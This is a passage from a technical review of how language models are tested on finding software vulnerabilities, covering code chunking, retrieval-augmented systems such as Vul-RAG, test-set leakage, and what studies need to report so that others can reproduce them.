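File length also affected the comparison between models. Llama 3 had the smallest context window of the six models, and its published results cover only 1,442 of the 1,588 files, presumably because the longest ones didn't fit. It had the highest accuracy on SQL injection, 28% on 257 files, against 26% for GPT-4o on all 292. If the 35 missing files counted as failures, Llama 3's accuracy would fall to 24%, below all three OpenAI models. Leaving out long files avoids truncation but gives the model with the smallest window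 an easier test.

### Smaller pieces

Splitting long files can help models find more of the vulnerabilities in them. Sovrano and colleagues divided vulnerable files into chunks of up to 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters and asked about each chunk separately. With the best chunk size for each model and type of flaw, recall was on average 37% higher than with whole files. GPT-4 Turbo's recall on cross-site scripting rose from 24% to 40% with 500-character chunks. Its recall on path traversal rose only from 60% to 66%, with 6,500-character chunks.

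These gains are probably overstated. Sovrano and colleagues chose the best of four chunk sizes on the same files they used to report results, which inflates scores just as picking the best prompt does. Small chunks also make it easier to name the right line by luck, since a chunk may contain only a dozen lines instead of several hundred.

Chunking also gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm. The median file with a cross-site scripting flaw is 8,654 characters long, which makes 18 chunks of up to 500 characters. If a model wrongly flags a safe chunk 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 60% of safe files of that length (1 − 0.95¹⁸).

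The errors are unlikely to be random, however, because cutting up a file removes the evidence that code is safe. Sovrano and colleagues found that every model flagged a database query containing a user's name, although code outside the chunk had already made the name harmless. GPT-4o's false alarm about `erealloc` was the same kind of mistake. Shorter inputs reduced the distraction but again left out context the models needed.

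Mächtle and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by selecting code by what it does. Their program looks for paths that data from a web request can take to a dangerous operation, such as a database command. For each path, it gathers the relevant statements from all the functions involved into one short function, which they call a trace gadget.

One of their examples is a function that reads a value from a web request, or uses "DEFAULT" if there is none. It then writes a log message and passes the value to the database. The program turns this function into two trace gadgets, both without the log message. In one, the request value goes straight into the database command, which is a SQL injection vulnerability. In the other, the database receives only "DEFAULT", which is safe.

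Trace gadgets were 28% to 34% shorter than earlier representations of the same code. When Mächtle and colleagues used them as input for two existing detection methods, the false positive rate fell by 29% to 38%. Both methods used small models trained for the task, so larger models might benefit less.

The selection program can lose code. In a check, the trace gadgets reproduced the original output for 937 of 1,000 test programs. On code from real applications, the selection program produced no trace gadget for about a tenth of the entry points it tried. It also ignores error-handling code. The model would never see a flaw in the omitted code, and a score based only on successfully extracted code would not show the loss.

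The method also finds only flaws in which data travels from a known kind of source to a known kind of dangerous operation. The wrap-around in PostgreSQL would need a different starting point, and a missing permission check may leave no suspicious operation to start from.

### What the choice of code gives away

Mächtle and colleagues' program selects code using a standard list of dangerous operations, so it doesn't require a known flaw. Li and colleagues selected code by working outwards from a flaw they already knew. The resulting prompts may look similar, but someone searching for new flaws can use only the first method.

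A tester who gives a model a vulnerable function from a database, even without hints, has already done the search, which may be most of the work in a large project. Flaws that are visible in a small piece of code are also overrepresented in these databases. Li and colleagues kept only fixes that change code inside functions, and Sovrano and colleagues kept only fixes that change a single source file. A vulnerability that results from code in two files relying on different assumptions is likely to be missing from both collections.

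Testing one function at a time can still be realistic, because a scanner could submit every function in a project, but this produces many false alarms. In Li, Qi and colleagues' test, PDBERT found 60.5% of the vulnerable functions and correctly cleared 82% of the safe ones. Only 8% of its alarms were right, because about one function in 40 was vulnerable. At the same rates, 77% would have been right if half the functions had been vulnerable, as in tests on pairs.

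An agent that receives the whole project has to choose what to read. Its chance of finding a flaw in one run is:

chance of detection = chance of reading the relevant code × chance of recognising the flaw after reading it

For example, an agent that reads the relevant code in 60% of runs and recognises the flaw in 70% of those will find it in 42% of all runs. A test that supplies the relevant code directly would measure only the 70% recognition rate. The agent's own recognition rate may be lower if it has filled its context window with other files before it reaches the relevant code.

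Repeated runs won't help if the agent never opens the right file, perhaps because the file's name sounds unimportant.

Some systems give the model less choice about which code to examine. MacDonald and colleagues scanned the Caliptra firmware with one agent for each file, so the model could not skip a file altogether, yet the findings still varied widely.

In Wu and colleagues' scans of Pillow, the program that chose which places in the code the model would judge left out 16 of the 21 vulnerabilities that developers later fixed, so the model could not find them. A typical scan reported one of the 21. The detection rate is about 5% for the whole system, counting the 16 as misses, and 20% for the model alone, counting only the other five vulnerabilities.

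## How retrieved documents change the verdict

In retrieval-augmented detection, a search step retrieves documents from a knowledge base, such as a collection of past vulnerabilities and their fixes, and adds them to the prompt. The documents can describe flaws that became public after the model's training. Retrieval also adds variation, because the search may return different documents and models differ in how well they use the same ones.

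### From code to verdict in Vul-RAG

Vul-RAG, a system by Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), searches for flaws in the Linux kernel using a knowledge base of notes about past vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, GPT-3.5 read the faulty function, the fix and the CVE description, then wrote down what the function does, what caused the flaw and how the developers fixed it. It also replaced specific names with general descriptions so that the notes could apply to other code.

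To judge a new function, a language model first writes two summaries of it, a sentence on its purpose and a list of what it does. The two summaries and the code then serve as three separate search queries. Because a model writes the summaries, they can differ between runs, so the search can return different notes from the same knowledge base.

The search uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Each shared word adds this amount to the score:

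rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × document length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, and rarity is high for words that few documents contain. Du and colleagues set the constant k to 1.2 and b to 0.75, so a word that appears three times in a document of average length counts 1.57 times as much as it would if it appeared once.

Many other systems search by embedding. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and the search ranks documents by how closely their lists match the query's. This can connect "frees the buffer" with "releases the memory", where BM25 would match only the word "the". BM25 is better at finding exact terms, such as a CVE number.

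Vul-RAG takes the ten best notes for each of three queries and merges the lists by adding up each note's 1/rank. A note that comes second in all three lists scores 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5, so it ranks above a note that comes first in one list and is missing from the others, which scores 1.

The query can change which note ranks first. For a function affected by CVE-2023-1989, a search with the code alone returned CVE-2021-33034, which involves similar operations but has a different cause. A search with both the code and the summaries returned CVE-2023-1855, which has the same cause, a failure to handle events that arrive while a device is being removed.

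The detection model then checks the function against the notes one at a time. If the function has the cause described in a note and lacks the fix, the system reports it as vulnerable and stops. It clears the function only if no note leads to an alarm, so every extra note adds another chance of a false alarm. If each note wrongly triggers an alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, the system will flag 14% of safe functions with three notes and 40% with ten.

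Du and colleagues examined Vul-RAG's 40 errors on CWE-119 flaws, which involve memory access outside the proper bounds. In 12 of the 19 missed flaws, the knowledge base had no relevant note, and in 2 it had one but the search did not retrieve it. In the other 5, the model received a relevant note that was too vague. Of the 21 false alarms, 11 concerned code that prevented the flaw in a different way from the one described in the note, and 10 occurred after the model received irrelevant notes.

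### Five systems on the same pairs

Kaniewski and colleagues compared Vul-RAG with four other systems on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. SVD-Bench and Llama-VD find labelled functions with similar embeddings and add them to the prompt as examples. GRACE adds a single example, chosen partly for its similar syntax, and a description of the code's structure. VulTriage has a model guess up to two flaws and then searches for CWE descriptions that match.

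They ran all five systems with 22 open models. The table leaves out system-model combinations that fell below their threshold for readable answers, and the averages in the third column cover the five models that met the threshold with every system.

| System | Models that met the threshold | Average pairwise accuracy, five shared models | Lowest and highest model | Selected best model, three runs |
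|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG | 17 | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.22 | 0.22 ± 0.01 |
| VulTriage | 5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.21 ± 0.00 |
| GRACE | 22 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.17 | 0.17 ± 0.00 |
| Llama-VD | 22 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.15 ± 0.00 |
| SVD-Bench | 20 | 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.12 ± 0.01 |

Switching models changed the scores far more than repeating the run did, and it could reverse the ranking. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Vul-RAG scored 0.22 and VulTriage 0.07. With the 32-billion-parameter version, Vul-RAG fell to 0.16 and VulTriage rose to 0.21. A paper that tested only one of these models could have ranked either system first, depending on the model. The 0.01 gap between the two systems' best scores is too small to show which is better, because with 435 test pairs each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

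All these scores are below the 0.25 that coin flips would get. That doesn't make the systems worse than guessing, because a coin also gets 25% of pairs the wrong way round, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the patched one. On balanced pairs, the two shares are related to balanced accuracy like this:

balanced accuracy = (1 + share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed) / 2

In Du and colleagues' test, Vul-RAG with GPT-4 had a pairwise accuracy of 0.21 and a balanced accuracy of 0.61, so in nearly all the pairs it got wrong, it gave both versions the same verdict rather than reversing them. Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026), in *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, ran the system with newer open models and found that pairwise accuracy levelled off at about 0.30. They point out that their best score, 0.29, is only four points above random guessing. But among the models with that score, QwQ-32B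 had a balanced accuracy of 0.60 and so reversed only about 9% of pairs, while an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 and reversed about 15%. QwQ-32B was therefore somewhat better at telling the versions apart.

The five-system comparison reports pairwise accuracy and F1, which don't give the share of reversed pairs. It also has no condition without retrieved documents, so it can rank the retrieval systems but can't show whether any of them does better than the same model alone.

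### Testing the search

Kaniewski and colleagues also tested parts of the pipeline separately, using two common measures of search quality. Hit@k is the share of queries for which at least one of the top k documents is relevant. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes account of how high the first relevant document comes:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

Here r₁ is the rank of the first relevant document for the first query, and so on. A query with no relevant document adds 0. If the first relevant documents for three functions are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, Hit@3 is 67% and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58.

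A document counted as relevant if it had the same CWE label as the function, which is a generous standard. The label CWE-416, for example, covers all use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released. One such flaw might come from two threads interfering with each other and another from a mistake in counting references, so a note about one could be useless for finding the other.

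Matches also occur by chance, since 28% of the notes in Vul-RAG's knowledge base concern use-after-free flaws. Given the mix of flaws in the search tests, three notes drawn at random would include the right CWE about 27% of the time. Vul-RAG's search had a Hit@3 of 66% on functions from its own Linux test set, PairVul, but 43% on functions from PrimeVul.

LLM4Vuln, a sixth system, had a Hit@3 of 12% on PrimeVul. Its knowledge base covers 92 types of flaw but only 6 of the 23 in its own test set, so no search method could have found a matching document for the other 17.

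The model that writes the summaries had a large effect on the search. On PairVul functions, Vul-RAG's MRR ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 depending on that model. The model that writes the notes mattered much less, and MRR rose only from 0.56 to 0.58 between the smallest and largest versions tested. In LLM4Vuln, Phi-4 returned the words "Code snippet" as its summary of every function, so every search used the same useless query.

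Vul-RAG's search results come from samples of only 46 functions, so a Hit@3 of 66% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. All the models summarised the same functions, which removes some of this error when comparing them, but the best and worst of some 20 models would still differ by chance. The gap between 0.37 and 0.60 is therefore probably larger than the real difference.

### Changing the knowledge base

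In another test, Kaniewski and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the detection model, changed only the knowledge base, and measured pairwise accuracy on PairVul.

| Knowledge base | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the original notes | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.24 |
| Three quarters | 0.26 |
| All the original notes, written by GPT-3.5 | 0.23 |
| Notes rewritten by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.28 |
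| Notes rewritten by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.36 |
| Notes rewritten by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.32 |

Accuracy was three points lower with all of the notes than with three quarters of them. Kaniewski and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates or poor notes in the full collection may push better ones out of the top results. That is plausible, and accuracy on PrimeVul also peaked at three quarters. But even on all 586 pairs in PairVul, the difference between two independent scores of this size would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Repeating the test with different random quarters of the notes removed would show whether it is real.

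The rise from 0.23 to 0.36 is much harder to explain by chance. A single run on 46 pairs can't produce either score, so this test was presumably larger than the search tests. Rewriting the notes had barely improved the search, so most of the gain probably came from their content. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote the best set of notes and also used them for detection, and Kaniewski and colleagues suggest that a model may make better use of notes in its own style. Testing the same notes with other detection models would show whether the notes are simply better. The gain also depended on the test set, since the score with the same knowledge base was only 0.26 on PrimeVul.

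In the most revealing test, the knowledge base was built from the test set, so it contained a note on the flaw in each function. The search was almost perfect, with an MRR of 0.95 on PrimeVul, but average pairwise accuracy was only 0.51. Scores ranged from 0.13 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.73 for Qwen3.6-27B. To get a pair right, a model has to recognize that the patched version already contains the fix described in the note, and many of these models evidently couldn't do that reliably.

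The benchmark and component tests cover models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may use retrieved documents much better than these. Evidence on larger models is limited and mixed. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* cites a study of retrieval for Java vulnerabilities in which pairwise accuracy was 17% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 23% for GPT-5 and 32% for Llama 4 Maverick.

### How many documents, and in what form

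*ReVul-CoT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of retrieved documents in a related task, rating the severity of known vulnerabilities on a four-level scale. DeepSeek-V3.1 received the code and description of each vulnerability, along with the most similar past cases and their severity ratings.

| Past cases in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1% |
| 3 | 83.1% |
| 5 | 87.5% |
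| 7 | 79.9% |

The test set was a tenth of 12,070 records, so the fall of almost eight points between five and seven cases is too large to be sampling error. Chen and colleagues attribute it to redundant and distracting information. The best number of cases for vulnerability detection could be quite different, because past severity ratings are almost answers in this task, while a detection model has to work out whether a past flaw is also present in new code.

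They also varied how much the search relied on similar code versus similar descriptions. The mix they chose, 60% code and 40% description, did best. A search that relied more on code did worse, and code alone gave 72.5%. Descriptions alone gave 86.5%, only one point below the best mix. That gap is about 12 of some 1,200 cases, so it is weak support for their conclusion that combining the two works significantly better than either alone.

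How documents reach the model may also matter. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether 466 statements about CVEs were true or false, and ran each version of the test ten times.

| Context in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Documents from an embedding search | 57.6% |
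| Documents from a combined embedding and BM25 search | 62.5% |
| The same search, favouring documents with the right CVE number | 72.7% |
| Context selected and formatted by hand | 82.8% |

Without context, the model answered "false" every time, so ordinary embedding search did slightly worse than always answering "false". Borah and colleagues emphasise formatting, because the retrieved text often ran sentences and field names together. But the hand-prepared context also always had the right content, so the 10-point gap between the last two rows can't be attributed to formatting alone. A cleaner test would present the same documents in both layouts.

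Their main example isn't convincing either. The model answered "false" to the statement that a flaw affected Firefox for iOS, while the answer key had "true". But the retrieved document named Focus for iOS, a different browser from the same company, so "false" was a reasonable answer on that evidence.

Poorer context also made the results more sensitive to temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1 lowered accuracy by 3 points with the hand-prepared context and by 9 or 10 with the two combined searches. At temperature 1, the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points with the searches and about 1 with the hand-prepared context. Clear documents may reduce run-to-run variation, perhaps because the model less often gives two answers nearly equal probability.

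### When the knowledge base contains the answer

A retrieval test can accidentally give the model the answer if the knowledge base includes the CVE under test, because the search may return a description of the exact flaw and its fix. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 0.66 in the test with notes from the test set and 0.22 in the ordinary benchmark, although the two tests may not have covered exactly the same functions. At those rates, the score would rise from 0.22 to 0.26 if the knowledge base held the answers to 10% of the test functions.

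*QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2026) may have given models the fixes for the same vulnerabilities it tested them on. It tested five models on 15 CVEs from 2023, using a knowledge base of fixes for CVEs published up to July 2024, and describes no step that removed the test CVEs. With retrieval, GPT-4's share of correct verdicts with correct reasoning rose from 22% to 33%. Given that low score, the model probably didn't receive and understand the exact fix in most cases, but even a few such cases could account for a good part of the gain.

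Removing the exact test functions from the knowledge base isn't always enough, because one CVE can affect several functions. Du and colleagues put some functions from a CVE in the test set and others from the same CVE in the knowledge base. In one case, the search returned a note on the same CVE, but the note was so vague that the model still missed the flaw. Chen and colleagues kept test records out of their knowledge base, but they split the records by severity level and don't mention keeping records from the same CVE together. If two functions from one CVE ended up on different sides of the split, the search could find the same description with the correct rating attached. That might explain part of the jump from 41% to 83% with just three past cases.

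A safer split keeps all functions from the same CVE or changed by the same fix on one side. It also removes near-copies and limits the knowledge base to flaws published before those in the test set. PrimeVul splits its data by date, which is closer to how a security team would use such a system.

The choice of which collection to search can also reveal part of the answer. Vul-RAG has a separate knowledge base for each of its ten CWEs. If a test searches only the one for the correct CWE, it reveals the type of flaw before the model has read the code.

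### When the documents change between runs

A knowledge base is easy to update, which is one of the main attractions of retrieval. But a team that repeats a test after an update is testing a different system, even with the same model, prompt and code.

New documents can affect the results without being retrieved, because BM25 calculates a word's rarity from the whole collection. If "refcount" appears in 5 of 1,000 documents and someone adds 100 more that all contain it, its rarity score under the usual formula falls from 5.2 to 2.3. Older documents that ranked highly because of that word may then drop below others, so the model may receive a different set.

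Live web search is even less predictable, because pages and search rankings can change without the tester knowing. It can also return the answer, so the WordPress plugin researchers told their agents not to browse the internet.

Du, Chen, Kaniewski and their colleagues all used a fixed document collection within each test, so their results don't show how much updates or live search would change a score. A tester can measure this by saving the documents from several searches and running the detection model repeatedly on each saved set. Differences between runs on the same set come from the detection model, and any additional differences between sets come from the search. The formula given earlier for wording variance also applies here, with sets of documents in place of prompts.

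### Separating retrieval from detection

To learn why a retrieval system succeeds or fails, a tester can run the same detection model with no documents, with random documents, with retrieved documents and with ideal documents. The first two scores in this table are invented. The other two are Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's results with Vul-RAG, treated here as if they came from the same test.

| Condition | Pairwise accuracy | What the change from the row above measures |
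|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.15 | |
| Random documents | 0.12 | The effect of a longer prompt that mentions unrelated flaws |
| Retrieved documents | 0.22 | The benefit of choosing relevant documents |
| Ideal documents | 0.66 | The loss from gaps in the knowledge base and search errors |

The remaining gap from 0.66 to 1 comes from the detection model failing to use the right document. In this example, better retrieval could add up to 44 points. If the ideal documents had scored only 0.25, it could add at most 3.

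The comparison works only if the last three conditions use the same number of documents, of similar length and in the same layout. The random documents should be drawn several times from the same knowledge base, since one draw may happen to include something useful. At least one variant of the test should also give both versions of a pair the same documents. Otherwise, a small difference in the code could make the search return different documents, which could change the verdict even if the patch alone would not.

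An "ideal" document could be a note on the exact flaw under test, which is useful for diagnosis, but no real search for an unknown flaw could find one. A document about a different CVE with the same cause is more realistic. Du and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on 60 functions, after checking by hand that the knowledge base had relevant notes from other CVEs. Vul-RAG still had to find the notes itself. It found 83% of the vulnerable functions, and 76% of its alarms were correct. That works out to a balanced accuracy of about 78%, compared with 61% in their main test.

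Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with no examples, random examples and retrieved examples. They told the model that each function was vulnerable and asked which of four CWEs applied, with one or more correct answers. Its F1 was 36% with no examples and 74% with 20 retrieved ones. With ten examples, it named exactly the right set of CWEs for 48.6% of functions when the examples were retrieved and 38.9% when they were random. Using relevant examples therefore raised the share of exact matches by about 10 percentage points. Comparing retrieved examples only with no examples would also have counted any benefit of having examples at all.

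They also tried copying the labels of the retrieved examples, without using a language model. Copying from the single most similar function gave exactly the right answer 41.8% of the time, higher than the model's rate with ten random examples. With ten retrieved functions, the figure fell to 4.6%, but only because the rule combined all their labels and so named too many CWEs. Much of the answer was already in the nearest retrieved example, perhaps because the dataset contains many similar functions.

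## What a study must report to be reproducible

A team can't find out why its score differs from a published one unless it knows what the original researchers did. Papers on language models and security often leave out these details.

### What 72 papers left out

Evertz and colleagues searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of eight leading conferences in security and software engineering. From more than 1,000 candidates, they kept 72 papers that depended on a language model, including 15 on vulnerability detection, and checked each for nine pitfalls. The table shows three of the pitfalls.

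| Pitfall | Papers affected throughout | Affected in part or probably | Affected papers that discussed it | Reviewer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model not identified exactly | 53 (73.6%) | 9 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Input cut off to fit the model | 14 (19.4%) | 10 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Prompt the same for all models, or too basic | 13 (18.1%) | 10 | 5 | 0.77 |

Including the partial and probable cases, truncation affected 33.3% of the papers and prompt sensitivity 31.9%.

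Fifteen researchers shared the reviewing. Two of them rated each paper independently, then met to settle their differences. A larger group decided the 25 of 648 ratings still in dispute. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Evertz and colleagues report an average of 0.55 over all nine pitfalls, but their nine published values average 0.50.

The truncation figure is the least reliable of the three. When a paper didn't give its input lengths, the reviewers had to estimate them, which may explain the low agreement. The model identification figure is more reliable, but it depends on a strict rule. A paper failed if it left out any detail needed to identify the model, so one that gave an open model's exact version but not its quantization counted the same as one that gave only "GPT-4". The prompt rule is also strict, since it applies to any study that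 used one prompt for every model without explaining why.

Run-to-run variation isn't among the nine pitfalls, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 72 teams ran their tests only once.

### Rerunning studies of commercial models

Missing details matter when other researchers can't recover a result without them. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce published results that relied on language models. They collected 85 papers, 78 from one 2024 software engineering conference and 7 from another. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The researchers got five of the 18 to run, and reproduced two in part and none in full.

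Most of the obstacles had little to do with language models. Among the 18 papers, six had missing files, six had problems with software library versions, and five had bugs in the code. Retired models affected five. The team deliberately didn't contact the original authors, whose help might have easily fixed some of the 13 failures. Of the wider set of 85 papers, only 29 gave the temperature and only 22 described how they handled the context window. Eight didn't name the model.

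Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five working studies up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. They estimated the range that would contain 95% of new runs and checked whether the published score fell inside it. In one study, GPT-4 had correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but the best of 15 new runs reached 56%. Run-to-run variation can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The cause could be the GPT-4 snapshot, which the original paper hadn't identified, or the software for running the translated programs, which the new team had to rebuild.

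One of the two partial successes was a vulnerability detection study that tested GPT-3.5 on C and C++ code. Thirty runs of eight prompts cost about $36, and roughly two thirds of the published scores fell inside the ranges from these runs. Some of those ranges were very wide, which weakens the evidence that the scores were reproduced. With one prompt, precision varied from 50% to 82% between runs, so any published precision between those values would have counted as a match.

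Accuracy with the same prompt stayed between 50% and 54%. Precision can vary much more than accuracy when a model flags very little code. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, a precision of 70% and an accuracy of 52% would mean the model flagged only about 5% of the functions. Changing a few verdicts would change the precision a lot but hardly affect the accuracy.

### Reproducing the retrieval systems

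Studies of retrieval systems have more parts to describe, and most don't release them all. In August 2026, Kaniewski and colleagues found 31 studies of vulnerability detection with retrieval, of which 12 had public code or data and 6 had everything needed to run them. Four of the six had published results for at least one open model, and Kaniewski and colleagues ran each of those four systems three times on its original test data.

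| System | Models in the rerun | Difference from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-VD | Llama-3.1-8B | Under 1% for nearly all scores, 1.0% to 1.1% for recall |
| Vul-RAG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Under 1% for pairwise accuracy and recall, 2.5% for precision |
| SVD-Bench | Five models with about 7 billion parameters | Over 5% on Python and Java, smaller for some scores on JavaScript |
| LLM4Vuln | Three open models, with substitutes for GPT-4.1 | Over 5% |

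Kaniewski and colleagues called a result reproducible if the relative difference was below 1%, weakly reproducible from 1% to 5%, and not reproducible above that. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40, for example, counts as a 20% difference.

SVD-Bench shows most clearly that a repeatable result may not be reproducible. Its code sets a seed, and the three new runs gave identical scores. Yet recall on Python differed from the published figures by an average of 58%. For CodeQwen1.5-7B, recall was 0.20 instead of the published 0.52. A team that saw only the three matching runs might have thought the result was reliable, even though the match showed only that the seed worked.

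Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although a different seed might have changed the recall somewhat. F1 scores on Python fell for every model, from between 0.15 and 0.18 in the published results to between 0.09 and 0.11 in the new ones. A shared cause is more likely, such as a library version, the retrieved examples or the program that reads the answers, which Kaniewski and colleagues had made more tolerant for some systems. The original answers to individual test cases would narrow this down. For example, if the text of an answer was similar in both studies but the verdict differed, the program that reads the answers would be the most likely cause.

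Llama-VD's scores, by contrast, were easy to reproduce but are little evidence of its ability to recognise a patch. The rerun reproduced an F1 of about 0.66 on PrimeVul, but the same system with the same model got only 12% of pairs right in Kaniewski and colleagues' separate benchmark of vulnerable and patched code.

LLM4Vuln uses GPT-4.1 to summarise code and judge answers, even when an open model does the detection. Kaniewski and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with two smaller models so that they used only open models. They acknowledge that this was no longer the original system, so the mismatch between their results and the published ones is not evidence against the published results.

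The earlier *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, by Kaniewski and colleagues, reproduced that system's pairwise accuracy of 0.26 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The averages matched, but the results differed by type of flaw. On CWE-125 (out-of-bounds reads), the two studies were 13 percentage points apart, although that is only four or five of the 35 pairs.

With a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, pairwise accuracy fell from a published 0.30 to 0.22. The computer ran out of memory on 21 of the 586 pairs, mostly those with long functions, and the program dropped them from the score. Even if the model had got all 21 right, its accuracy would have been (0.22 × 565 + 21) / 586, or 0.25, so the dropped pairs can't explain the whole fall. The original team used the model through an online service, which may have run it with different software or numerical precision.

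### How close is close enough

The two reproduction projects used different tests, and each test has a weakness. Angermeir and colleagues' ranges make it easier for unstable scores to pass, as the precision figures show. The other project's 1% limit is too strict for low scores. For a pairwise accuracy of 0.26 on 586 pairs, it allows a difference of only one or two pairs. The three new runs of Vul-RAG scored 0.25, 0.25 and 0.27, so each would have missed the limit on its own, even though their average matched the published figure.

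It makes more sense to compare the gap with the variation between runs. If the original score is an average of m runs, the new one is an average of k runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of s, then:

standard error of the gap = s × √(1/m + 1/k)

If the standard deviation between runs, s, is 0.01, and one original run is compared with three new ones, the standard error of the difference is 0.012. Run-to-run variation could then easily explain a gap of up to about 0.02. The formula leaves out variation between test cases because both teams use the same ones. It also assumes that the runs are independent, so three identical runs with a fixed seed count as one. Readers can use the formula only if at least one of the studies reports how much its runs varied.

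### The reporting list

| What to report | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot or commit, means of access, and dates of the runs | One name can cover several versions |
| Quantization, serving software and library versions | They can shift the scores for each token or stop the code from running |
| Temperature, top-p, seed, reasoning effort and output limit | They control sampling and how long the model can work |
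| Full prompts, all versions tried, and how the final one was chosen | Wording changes scores, and choosing the best prompt inflates them |
| Number of runs, and the result for every case in every run | Averages hide changed verdicts |
| Test set version, input lengths in tokens, and share truncated | The model may not have received the faulty line |
| Knowledge-base version, and the documents retrieved for each case, in order | The same query can return different documents |
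| Answer-reading program, judge and its prompt, and number of unreadable answers | The same answers can get different scores |
| Agent software, tools, limits on steps and time, and web access | They determine what the agent could read, including published answers |
| Tokens used, money spent and machine time | Another team has to know whether it can afford a rerun |

A study should name the model snapshot it tested, because results can differ greatly between snapshots. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same hate speech detection test on two snapshots of GPT-4, recall was 82% with the first and 41% with the second. They also recommend reporting whether the researchers used a programming interface or a website, because the provider may add different hidden instructions or filters to each. For tests that last several weeks, such as the WordPress scans, a date range is more useful than a single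 date.

When a detail is unavailable, a study should say so rather than leave a blank, which a reader might take for an oversight. Providers rarely publish the quantization of their hosted models, for example, and Evertz and colleagues wrote "not disclosed by provider" in that column of their tables. A study should also say when a service doesn't let testers choose a setting, such as temperature.

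The result for every case in every run is the most useful item on the list. With it, readers can calculate how often all runs agree on a case, compare two models on the same flaws, account for flaws that come from the same project, and score unreadable answers by a different rule. Five runs on 400 functions produce 2,000 verdicts, which fit in a small text file. The model's full answers take more space but also let readers check the scoring.

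The age of the test set matters because a model may have seen the answers in training. Evertz and colleagues trained a small model on three vulnerability datasets and then added a fifth of each test set to its training data, which raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. They also tested whether seven larger models had memorised PrimeVul. None could complete any of 100 commit messages and 100 functions when given the first half of each. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. Researchers should still compare the dates of their test cases with the model's training cutoff.

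It also helps to state which results a rerun should match exactly. In the materials for their paper, Evertz and colleagues promise that a rerun will give the same count of functions over 512 tokens, since counting them involves no chance. For the tests on hosted models, they expect a rerun to show differences between snapshots but say the figures may vary somewhat.

### How the guidelines compare

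Several groups have published guidance on parts of this list. Evertz and colleagues keep an online appendix of recommendations for each pitfall. These cover identifying the model, documenting prompts, measuring truncation and checking automatic labels by hand.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025; last revised June 2026) sets out eight guidelines. It separates requirements from recommendations, and both vary by type of study, so those for a benchmark differ from those for a study that uses a model to label data. Two of the guidelines are especially relevant to vulnerability tests. The first is to report session traces, the logs of what the model and the surrounding software did. With these, a reader can see whether an agent that missed a flaw ever opened the file that contained it. The second is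 to include an open model as a baseline, because others can still run it after a commercial model is withdrawn.

The US government's standards institute, NIST, has also drafted guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first draft until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the practices are voluntary.

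*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators who adjust a prompt record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would reveal a score picked from 17 attempts. Evaluators should also check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The document refers readers elsewhere for guidance on agents, so it doesn't fully cover scans of whole projects.

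Advice differs on whether every model should get the same prompt. Evertz and colleagues say researchers should ideally optimise the prompt for each model. The network recommends the same scoring rules for every model but says that whether the prompts should match depends on the purpose of the test. It reasons that a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model could do. A study can be reproducible under either policy, as long as the researchers publish every prompt and say which model received it.

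Another NIST publication, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and split the variance into its sources. Like the item response model in *Silent Failures*, these models need the results for individual cases, so a table of average scores isn't enough.

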